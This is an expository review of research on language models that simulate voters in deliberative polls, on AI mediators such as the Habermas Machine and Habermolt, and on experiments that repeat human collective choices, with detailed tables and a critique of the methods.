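The main results concern five statements about "those people", such as "they just don't know enough", which participants rated from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab take "those people" to mean the opposing party and read a positive average shift in the ratings as growing hostility.

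| | Voters or personas | Shift | 95% confidence interval | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 526 | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | +0.41 to +0.59 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | −1.43 to −1.29 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | −1.19 to −0.89 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | −1.56 to −1.29 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | −0.01 to +0.05 | Rigidity |

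The clearest comparison is between GPT-5.1 and Gemini, because both simulated all 526 voters. They received identical personas, briefings and questions, but their shifts have opposite signs and differ by 1.86 points. A researcher who used only GPT-5.1 would conclude that balanced information makes Americans more hostile to their opponents. The other three models simulated only 100 voters each, but their margins of error are at most about 0.15 points, too small to explain differences of this size.

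GPT-5.1's personas moved the opposite way from people on four of the five statements about opponents, but on only 12 of 47 policy questions. Wali and Tayyab see this as a sign that the failure is specific to questions about political identity. The contrast is statistically weak because there are only five statements about opponents, and it is not significant after their correction for multiple tests.

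### A statement scored backward

The size of the overshoot is less certain than its direction. Four of the five statements are unflattering, so agreeing with them indicates hostility, but the fifth is that the opponents "have good reasons". Wali and Tayyab average all five without reversing the fifth, so when people agreed with it more, the average counted the change as hostility. The last row of this table corrects the error.

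| Statement about "those people" | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| Believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| Are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| Look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Published average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with "good reasons" reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

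The correction triples people's shift, so Gemini's shift is about twice as large as theirs instead of six and a half times as large. GPT-5.1 still shifts in the opposite direction.

The two models rank differently if a researcher compares final opinions instead of shifts. On the four unflattering statements, real voters' average agreement fell from 6.8 to 6.3. Gemini's personas started close to the voters, at 6.6, but fell to 5.0. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the wrong direction, from 5.5 to 6.1, but ended closer to the voters than Gemini's did.

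GPT-5.1 was also poor at predicting individuals. Wali and Tayyab compared each persona's shifts with those of the voter it represented, leaving out cases where either did not move. On average, a persona moved the opposite way on 52.6 percent of the statements. They take this as evidence that the reversal is widespread, but shifts unrelated to the voters' would also go the opposite way about half the time.

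### Briefings about pasta and chess

Wali and Tayyab tested whether political content caused the shifts by replacing the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini then both shifted by −0.75. The researchers conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, since the two models behave alike without it.

The result supports that conclusion, but it also shows a weakness in the before-and-after measure. An article about pasta changed the personas' feelings toward their opponents more than a weekend of deliberation changed people's, even though it gave no reason to think better of those opponents. The Dallas event had a control group of 844 voters who answered the surveys without any briefing or discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports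 that these voters' feelings toward the other party stayed practically the same.

Placing any long text before the question can apparently change a model's answer. If the −0.75 comes from adding text, whatever its content, and the effects add up, the political content moved GPT-5.1 by +1.25 and Gemini by −0.61. The two models would still respond in opposite directions, but more than half of Gemini's apparent response to the briefing would have nothing to do with politics.

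### Self-sycophancy and simpler explanations

Sycophancy in a language model usually means agreeing too readily with the user. Wali and Tayyab propose that their personas show "self-sycophancy", in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of working out how such a person would respond to the briefing. In their account, GPT-5.1 has learned a stereotype of partisans as hostile to the other party, and political text triggers it.

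Their best evidence comes from a test that named the party. A Republican persona, for example, rated either "Democrats just don't know enough" or the same statement about Republicans. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted by +0.24 when the statement was about the other party and by −1.09 when it was about the persona's own. Format and question order can't explain the gap, because the format was the same in both cases and each prompt contained only one question.

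Gemini's results fit the account less well. Its personas shifted by −0.34 on statements about the other party and +0.42 on statements about their own. Most of the statements are unflattering, so the positive shift suggests that the personas became more critical of their own side, although Wali and Tayyab call the pattern a stereotype of favoritism toward one's own party.

Other results make it doubtful that partisan stereotypes are the main cause. GPT-5.1's independents, who have no opposing party, shifted more (+0.69) than its Democrats (+0.37) or Republicans (+0.41). Removing the party from Gemini's persona descriptions reduced its overshoot only from 6.5 to 4.3 times the published human shift. When the researchers gave Democrats' profiles a Republican label, Gemini's shift changed from −1.49 to −1.87, and the opposite swap changed it from −1.59 to −1.72. The label somewhat affected the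 size of the shift, but the personas became much less hostile with either label.

Ambiguous wording is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The original prompt refers to "those people" without identifying them. A 2025 event in Pennsylvania, described in the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025), also used the statement about good reasons, but applied it to "the people who disagree strongly with you". If the 2019 survey had a similar introduction, respondents knew whom they were rating, while the personas had to guess.

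Naming the party shrank the gap between the models from about 1.9 points to 0.6. Among Gemini's Democrats and Republicans, the average shift was about −1.5 with the vague wording and −0.34 with the party named. Among GPT-5.1's partisans, it was about +0.4 and +0.24, so the two models' average shifts were still in opposite directions.

Even within a single model, a change in wording can reverse the sign of a result. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had models play Chilean adults who chose between pairs of policy proposals. The prompt gave each person's position on a numerical left–right scale. The researchers then labeled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" for one model, Qwen3-32B. They compared which proposals divided left from right among the personas and among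 humans. The correlation was −0.442 before the change and +0.409 afterward.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia found that swapping the positions of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 percent of choices across the models and countries they compared. They conclude that accuracy depends on the combination of model, prompt and setting. GPT-5.1's reversal may depend on the prompt as well as the model.

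*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models also tend to lean toward whatever arguments a prompt contains. A briefing with good arguments for both sides might therefore make opponents seem more reasonable, even if the model doesn't stereotype the persona. That would fit the results for Gemini, Claude and Llama, but not for GPT-5.1, which treated the two parties differently. Self-sycophancy remains a plausible explanation for that difference, though Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that behavior alone can't show what happens inside the model.

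### Reading other participants' answers

In the main test, each persona reads its briefing alone. In the second and third rounds of an exploratory version, Wali and Tayyab added statements from other personas, labeled by party, between the briefing and the question.

With GPT-5.1, the personas moved the wrong way on one statement, down from four, and the average shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17. With Gemini, the overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the published human shift, or nearly four points on the ten-point scale. The same discussion format therefore brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human results but moved Gemini further from them, so an experimenter can't judge a format without specifying the model.

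The test had no equivalent of the Korean study's sealed monologues, so the other participants' arguments may not have caused these changes. Asking Gemini to reason step by step, or placing the persona before the briefing, helped very little and still left its shift more than five times the published human one.

### A weekend in Dallas and a written briefing

Besides reading, the real voters met in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts on each of five subjects. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, they also held town-hall discussions with presidential candidates. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth toward Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats by 14.

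Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. If the same was true of the Dallas briefings, reading them would have produced an average change close to zero in people, and DeepSeek's average change would be the most realistic of the five. Its individual answers would still be unrealistic, because 97 percent of them moved by less than one point, compared with about a quarter of people's. People's ratings moved by about two points on average, but in both directions, so most of the movement canceled out.

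Fishkin and colleagues also warn that information alone can entrench partisans further, which would make GPT-5.1's reversal less surprising. Wood and Porter, whom Wali and Tayyab cite, found almost no such effect among 10,100 people. The Dallas event had no group that only read the briefings, so its results can't show which model responds to briefings most realistically.

### Why rerunning one model hides the problem

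Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation in a model's result, but not the effect of tendencies the model learned in training, which are the same in every run. Suppose the average shift in a single run of GPT-5.1 varied around +0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 100 runs would have a standard error of 0.1/√100, or 0.01. A researcher would know GPT-5.1's shift precisely, but the 100 runs would not show that Gemini's was −1.36.

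Wali and Tayyab did not repeat the main test at temperature 0, so they can't say how much its results vary between identical runs. But they did run Gemini again at temperature 0.7. On the answers that were valid both times, the shift was −1.55 instead of −1.36, a difference of about a tenth of the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.1.

To measure this gap, an experimenter has to run the whole simulation separately with each model. Putting several models in one committee, as in some of the policy committees, would not work because their tendencies would be combined in a single verdict.

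Results also depend on other choices made along with the model. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated answers to two psychological questionnaires with 252 combinations of model, sampling setting, demographic detail and way of presenting the questions. Combinations that reproduced one feature of the human data well often reproduced another poorly. Cummins also reanalyzed part of Argyle and colleagues' 2023 study with 66 configurations, and the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried many defensible configurations and reported only the best could make the method look far more accurate than it is.

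Wali and Tayyab ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, with GPT-5.1's reasoning switched off. Models released since then may behave differently, but a newer model is not necessarily a safer choice. In the surveys by Jang and colleagues, GPT-6-sol's average error was no smaller than that of the much older GPT-4.1-mini. On three of five questions, 97 to 100 percent of the American personas played by GPT-6-sol chose the same answer.

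## AI mediators and the choices built into them

In the experiments described so far, language models played the participants. An AI mediator can also work with real people, who write down their opinions and get back a statement that the group might accept. The choice of model, which had large effects on the simulated American voters, is one of several choices that shape this statement.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

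The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Participants communicate privately with the machine and never talk to one another. A group of about five people spends about 15 minutes on each question.

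Each member writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. All the opinions go into the prompt of a language model trained to write group statements. The model drafts 16 candidate statements, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). A second model reads each member's opinion separately and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. The software then holds an election with these predicted rankings and keeps only the winner.

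The machine does this four times with fresh drafts, so the members see four statements. They rank the four themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member then writes a private critique of the winner. The machine drafts new statements with the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques in its prompt, and the members rank the new statements. At the end, they choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

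The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. One statement beats another if more members rank it higher, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If the victories form a circle, the rule compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect the statements. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which nearly identical statements don't split the vote.

### What the participants preferred

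The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements that their group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. None of the mediators was a professional, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform an experienced one.

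In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To rule out the possibility that people simply like a text better after putting more work into it, the researchers had another set of groups write critiques and then compare statements that used the critiques with statements that ignored them. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

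The critiques also moved the statements toward the minority. Tessler and colleagues gave every opinion and statement a position on a numerical scale from disagreement to agreement, then treated each statement as a weighted average of the two sides:

position = w × (minority's average) + (1 − w) × (majority's average)

The minority's weight w was 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched its average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at −1, the revision would move the statement from +0.42 to +0.28. The researchers suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticizes it, and the revision then incorporates those critiques.

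The members' own opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions and the initial minority in 20 to 26 percent. Agreement within groups, measured as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

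### Where a different statement could have won

Several parts of this procedure could change the final text even if the members wrote exactly the same opinions:

| Part of the procedure | In the Habermas Machine | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws behind the drafts | New in each run | Different drafts enter the election |
| Number of drafts | 16 in each of four batches | More drafts make an unusual compromise likelier to appear |
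| Model that predicts rankings | Trained on earlier participants' ratings | A draft can lose before anyone reads it |
| Voting rule | Schulze | A majority favorite may lose to a compromise |
| Rounds of critique | One | The minority's weight may rise further or fall back |

Only the random draws produce rerun variance. The other four are design parameters.

The random draws matter most for statements that the model seldom writes. If 5 percent of its drafts contain a certain compromise, the chance that a batch of 16 contains none is 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent. The chance that all four batches lack it is only about 4 percent, but the compromise still has to win the predicted election in its batch before any member sees it. Members would also write different critiques of a different initial winner, and those critiques would shape the revised statement.

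The four statements that the members rank all come from running the same automated step on the same opinions. Comparing them would show how much that step varies between runs, but Tessler and colleagues don't report doing this. They also don't report repeating the whole procedure with one set of opinions, so how much the Habermas Machine's results vary between runs remains unknown.

Their virtual citizens' assembly comes closest to a repetition. Its 200 participants, chosen to resemble the UK population, discussed the same nine questions in small groups. There was some evidence that opinions shifted in a common direction on five of the questions. For example, support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39 to 51 percent. The assembly was not an exact repetition, though, because every group had different members.

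A shared shift could also come from bias in the machine, as it did when the simulated Korean citizens drifted toward the model's usual answer. The researchers tested whether groups moved further toward a position when the machine's statements favored it. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15), but the estimate was positive, so the test doesn't exclude a modest influence.

### Highest average or best worst score

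An earlier DeepMind system used predicted scores instead of predicted rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had a model draft 16 statements and a second model predict how strongly each member would agree with each one. A social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group, then chose among the drafts:

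W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted score of member i, n is the number of members, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, W is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest individual score, so the draft that is best for the least satisfied member ranks highest.

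Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla discuss speed limits, and the model predicts these scores out of 10:

| Draft | Ann | Ben | Carla | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limits everywhere | 9 | 9 | 2 | **6.67** | 5.45 | 2 |
| Lower them only in towns | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.33 | **6.07** | 4 |
| Keep them, but enforce them near schools | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.65 | **5** |

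Each formula selects a different policy. The Schulze method would select lower limits everywhere, because Ann and Ben both rank that draft first. Using rankings avoids assuming that Ann's 8 means the same as Carla's 8, but it omits how strongly Carla objects.

Small errors can change the result here too. If the model's estimate of Ann's score for lower limits everywhere is two points too low, the average favors lower limits in towns instead. The same happens if the first draft is not among the 16.

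With real groups, however, the choice of formula did not have the intended effect. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* describes a test in which people rated statements that the three formulas had selected. Each formula's statements should have scored highest on the measure it was meant to maximize, such as the average rating, but none showed this advantage. The only difference clearly beyond chance was the opposite of what was expected, since statements chosen for the highest average did better on the lowest rating than statements chosen to maximize the lowest rating.

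Bakker and colleagues think that choosing by the average already raises the lowest score, so the formulas favor drafts that people rate about equally. Errors in the predictions may also contribute, because underestimating one score can change the lowest. The test compared the statements' ratings but not their texts, so the formulas may still have picked statements with different recommendations.

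On questions that divided the group, a statement chosen from 16 drafts won at least mild agreement from every member in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 31.9 percent for a single draft from the same model. This suggests that drafts based on the same opinions differ in ways people notice, so the result depends more on chance when a mediator writes only one draft.

Bakker and colleagues also left some members' opinions out of the prompt without telling them, and those members agreed with the statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale.

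### Other models, rules and prompts

Bakker and colleagues also compared mediator models on the same opinions. A version with 70 billion parameters beat one with 1.4 billion in 59.4 percent of comparisons. But when only the small model was trained on people's ratings, it beat the large one about three-quarters of the time. Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer model that had only received instructions. All these models are now old, but the results show that size or release date alone is a poor guide to choosing a mediator.

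Chooi and colleagues question the voting rule. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone ranks the neutral statements equally, the Schulze method selects the insult. Chooi and colleagues would instead give every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30 percent of the voters could block a statement if all its members preferred more than 70 percent of the possible statements to it.

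The critical ε measures how badly a statement fails this standard. It is the smallest increase in the threshold that leaves no group able to block the statement. If a group with 30 percent of the voters prefers 85 percent of the alternatives to the statement, ε must be at least 0.15. A value of 0 means that no group can block the statement.

Chooi and colleagues also calculate that ln(1/δ)/ε random drafts are enough to include, with probability 1 − δ, at least one whose critical ε is no higher than the chosen ε. With 95 percent probability, the lowest critical ε is at most about 0.19 among 16 drafts and about 0.05 among 64. These are worst-case figures, and the mediator still has to identify the good draft.

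To compare methods, they had GPT-5-mini play 100 voters who ranked 100 statements on a topic. Each method saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. Some methods chose an existing statement, while in others a language model wrote a new one from a prompt. The table gives the average critical ε on abortion, where lower is better:

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
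| Proportional veto | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | – |
| Model sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model sees the topic and 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model also sees the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees the topic and the voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

On abortion, even a model that knew nothing about the voters wrote an acceptable statement when the group was mixed. When the voters were conservative, three of the four prompts did worse than a random statement. Chooi and colleagues had expected the models to struggle here, because the models' training suits them to the general population. A mediator that does well with a balanced group can therefore serve a one-sided group badly, and more information in the prompt helps but may not be enough. Abortion was the extreme case; on healthcare, all four prompts did better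 than a random statement for conservative voters.

Because the voters were simulated, these figures measure how well a method satisfies GPT-5-mini's version of them. The figures are also averages over different sets of voters, so they don't show how much a second statement, generated with the same prompt for the same voters, would differ from the first.

Some AI systems act as facilitators, which join a discussion in progress instead of drafting a statement from private opinions. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) gave facilitators different strategies in discussions among simulated users. The strategy influenced the conversation to some extent, but the facilitators kept intervening even when there was no need. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) later compared human experts with language models, using excerpts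 from online discussions. According to the summary in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), the models were more eager to intervene than the experts.

These design choices matter when comparing facilitation strategies. If a facilitator always speaks, an instruction to speak only when necessary may have little effect. A participant whose task is to guide the others can also affect the outcome considerably, as the Chair did in the policy committee on immigration.

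### Habermolt and agents that stand in for their users

People using the Habermas Machine write opinions and critiques and rank statements themselves. On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents do these tasks for them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions by May 2026.

An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a free-text memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own. The Schulze method then determines the current winner. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them about the topic. They can correct anything it has written.

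A deliberation on Habermolt has no fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the software puts it in the middle of each earlier agent's ranking until that earlier agent checks in again. The winner can therefore depend on when agents arrive and when someone reads the result, even if no user has changed their mind.

Low and colleagues tested fidelity indirectly, by measuring how similar the opinions in a deliberation were to one another. They used cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as two texts become more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

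The researchers take this as a sign that the model's view may replace the user's, much as the Korean personas resembled one another more than real people did. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and similar opinions can still be accurate. A direct test would compare opinions users write themselves with those their agents give.

User corrections provide little additional evidence. Only eight of 91 users had ever revised an opinion, and the rest may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have looked at them.

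For ten deliberations, Low and colleagues compared the platform's winning statement with statements that nine other methods produced from the same opinions. Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For each agent, the judge decided whether the statement represented the agent's user better than one from a plain prompt did. It also rated from 1 to 5 how concrete the statement was as a basis for policy. The table shows the platform and the three methods that used a single prompt:

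| Method | Preferred to plain prompt (GPT / Claude) | Concreteness (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Plain prompt | 50% / 50% by definition | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Prompt to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Prompt for the strongest position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |

Both judges found that asking for specifics made the statement much more concrete. Low and colleagues conclude that the agents would not recognize this statement as their own, but only the GPT judge's results support that conclusion. The Claude judge preferred the specific statement to the plain one in 87 percent of cases. The choice of model thus affects both what a mediator writes and whether a test finds it representative.

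Each method produced only one statement per deliberation, so the comparison doesn't show how much a method's statements vary between runs. With ten deliberations and no reruns, some of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) describe what a more direct test of fidelity would require. They used data from groups of three to five people in the UK who wrote opinions, then read and criticized a draft consensus statement. They fine-tuned language models to write as particular members of these groups and concluded that training such representatives is feasible.

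In their definition, a representative doesn't have to copy a person's words, because many differences in style have no effect on the result. But resembling the person at each step isn't enough either, since small errors can build up over several steps. What counts is whether the group ends up with equally good outcomes. The measure is

max L(E[Q(ω)] with the people, E[Q(ω)] with the representatives)

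where ω is the final statement, Q scores it (for example, by how much each member approves of it), E is the average over possible runs, and L is the size of the difference. The maximum covers all the mediators and scores under consideration, so a representative must do well with every one of them.

Because the definition uses averages over possible runs, one run can't show that a representative meets it. An average can also hide variation between runs. Suppose a group's own statements always score 6 out of 10 for approval, while its representatives' statements score 9 half the time and 3 the other half. Both average 6, but the representatives' result depends on chance. The definition distinguishes the two cases only if Q also includes a measure such as the share of statements that score below 5.

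### Whether a mediator should aim at consensus

All these systems assume that a good result is a statement many people can accept. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarizes several objections. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organized to produce consensus, and that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. Palomo Hernández points out that the optimization target, the training data and the method of combining opinions each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. A system that optimizes for agreement may hide a conflict of values by finding wording that everyone can accept.

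Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair, even if they don't share every view in it. They call this "settled disagreement" and regard it as a shared basis for later proposals.

This answers the charge that the machine must produce artificial unanimity, but not the objection to what it optimizes for. A statement that describes the disagreement honestly can win only if enough members are likely to rank it above one that plays the disagreement down. High endorsement alone doesn't show that a statement represents the conflict fairly, or that it can count as an expression of the group's values.

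Zaghouani proposes a score that would reward statements for endorsement, for covering the main clusters of opinion and for including minority views, and would deduct points for leaving out important critiques. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree beforehand on how much each part may count. Changing the weights could change which statement is selected from the same drafts, so the choice of weights would remain contestable, but participants would know about it and have a say in it. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for testing, so there is no evidence yet on whether groups could agree on the weights.

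## How much human groups vary when a discussion is repeated

A real panel might have decided differently with other members or on another weekend, so a simulated verdict that changes from run to run may be less unreliable than it looks. The Shin-Kori panel and America in One Room can't show how likely a different result was, because each met only once. A few experiments have repeated a collective choice many times with people, but the largest left out the discussion.

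### Eight music charts from the same 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes two experiments on a website built for the study, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In total, 14,341 people took part, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers.

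In each experiment, the software sent about 1,400 visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately, so the eight worlds repeat one process with different people.

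The unpredictability u of a song is the difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. The divergence D(t) between policy committees is also an average over all pairs. If a song gets 1, 2 and 6 percent of the downloads in three worlds, the differences are 1, 5 and 4 percentage points, and u is their average, 3.3 points.

Some of this difference would arise by chance even if visitors did not influence each other. In the first experiment, an average song had only about 17 downloads per world, and counts that small vary by chance. To measure this chance variation, Salganik and colleagues split the independent visitors into two random halves, compared the halves' charts, and repeated this 1,000 times. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did. They differed even more in the second experiment, where the page listed the songs by popularity,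 which made other people's choices more noticeable.

Salganik and colleagues found that the songs that did best in the independent condition never did very badly in any world, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Influence could therefore change a song's rank most when listeners had no strong common preference for or against it.

False information about popularity can also become true. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which researchers reversed a music chart and showed it to new visitors. Most songs then moved toward the popularity shown on the false chart.

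### Issues that changed parties

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design to study political opinions instead of music downloads. They asked equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and the taxation of foreign companies. They had used pretests to help choose statements on which people had few settled or partisan opinions.

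The first experiment had 2,271 participants in ten worlds. In eight worlds, the color of the text showed which party had agreed more so far, blue for Democrats and red for Republicans. In the other two, the text was always purple.

On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely to agree in one world and Republicans in another. In one world, for example, most Democrats supported a statement about student character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds these positions were reversed. Across all pairs of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree differed 49 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. At least one party's majority switched sides in 40 percent of the comparisons.

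To measure these differences, Macy and colleagues subtracted the share of Republicans who agreed from the share of Democrats who agreed. This partisan gap differed by 0.28 on average between two worlds with influence. For example, agreement could be 14 points higher among Democrats in one world and 14 points higher among Republicans in the other. The paper reports a difference of only 0.006 for the worlds without influence, which is hard to believe because sampling error alone should produce about 0.07 in groups of this size. The difference between worlds with influence is still about four times 0.07.

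The first ten people to respond to a statement strongly influenced which party adopted it. Their partisan gap correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who responded later. The gap in the worlds without influence was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.18 in one part of the paper and 0.43 in another.

The effect was weaker in a second experiment with 2,310 people. Participants first had to explain why a party might hold the opinion and predict which party would agree more, with a $100 prize for the best predictions. The worlds still diverged, but opinion in the worlds without influence (0.69) now predicted the outcome better than the first ten answers did (0.42). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted participants' attention from the crowd to the content of the statement.

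It is less clear how long such accidents last. Salganik and colleagues thought more visitors would not have changed their results much, because their measure of unpredictability had stayed fairly stable. But in a reanalysis that Macy and colleagues discuss, van de Rijt found that the music worlds were converging toward the song ranking formed without social influence. The partisan worlds showed no such convergence.

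Macy and colleagues attribute the contrast to what people could see. Every download of an unpopular song raised its visible count a little, which helped the song recover. A single Republican who agreed with a "Democratic" statement usually changed nothing on the next person's screen.

These experiments probably show more variation than familiar political questions would, since the researchers looked for issues without settled opinions. Variation was also more likely in the policy committees of Shimao and colleagues, whose options were written to be about equally attractive. Neither result measures how often repeated discussions would end in different decisions when most people already lean one way. However, participants in the partisan worlds never spoke to one another, and Macy and colleagues expect that they would have influenced each other more in a chat room.

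### Two topics in reverse order

Experiments inside real deliberations are much smaller. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports on a deliberative poll held over a weekend in March 2002 in New Haven, Connecticut. Its 132 participants discussed the future of the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers divided them at random into 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday, every group returned to both topics.

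The table shows average opinion on two indices that run from −1 to 1. A positive number on the first means participants preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to keeping all the revenue in their own town. A positive number on the second means they preferred expanding the airport's passenger service to ending it.

| Index | Order | Before | After first topic | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing | Airport first | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
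| Tax sharing | Taxes first | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Airport expansion | Airport first | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Airport expansion | Taxes first | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |

Midway through Saturday, the two halves of the poll were on opposite sides of the tax question because only one half had discussed it. By Sunday, their positions were nearly the same. In both discussion orders, a voluntary agreement between towns beat every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote.

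The halves ended further apart on the airport, by 0.19, but they had already differed by 0.08 at the start. Their changes in opinion differed by 0.113, with a standard error of about 0.106, so chance could easily explain the difference.

This is some evidence that a human deliberation can reach a similar outcome when its agenda changes. It doesn't show that the order of speakers has no effect, because Farrar and colleagues changed the order of topics, and the joint session on Sunday gave both halves time to catch up. The study also reports averages over eight groups for each order instead of results for single groups, so two groups with the same agenda might have differed considerably.

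Familiarity with the issue seems to matter here too. In the year before the poll, the main regional newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Opinion moved much more on revenue sharing than on the airport, and Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation generally has larger effects on less prominent issues. A human baseline for one question may therefore be wrong for another.

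### Small groups within deliberative polls

Every deliberative poll partly repeats a discussion, because several small groups discuss the same issues with the same briefing materials. Pooled data from 21 polls, mostly in the United States and Britain, cover 372 small groups with 5,736 participants. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gives 2,601 cases.

Attitudes shifted differently from group to group. They were measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a group's average moved toward the nearer end in 45 percent of cases. In most of the others, it moved toward or past the middle. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60 percent of cases, but the standard deviation within a group fell by only 0.013 on average. Individual members' attitudes changed by an average of 0.2, but much of that movement canceled out.

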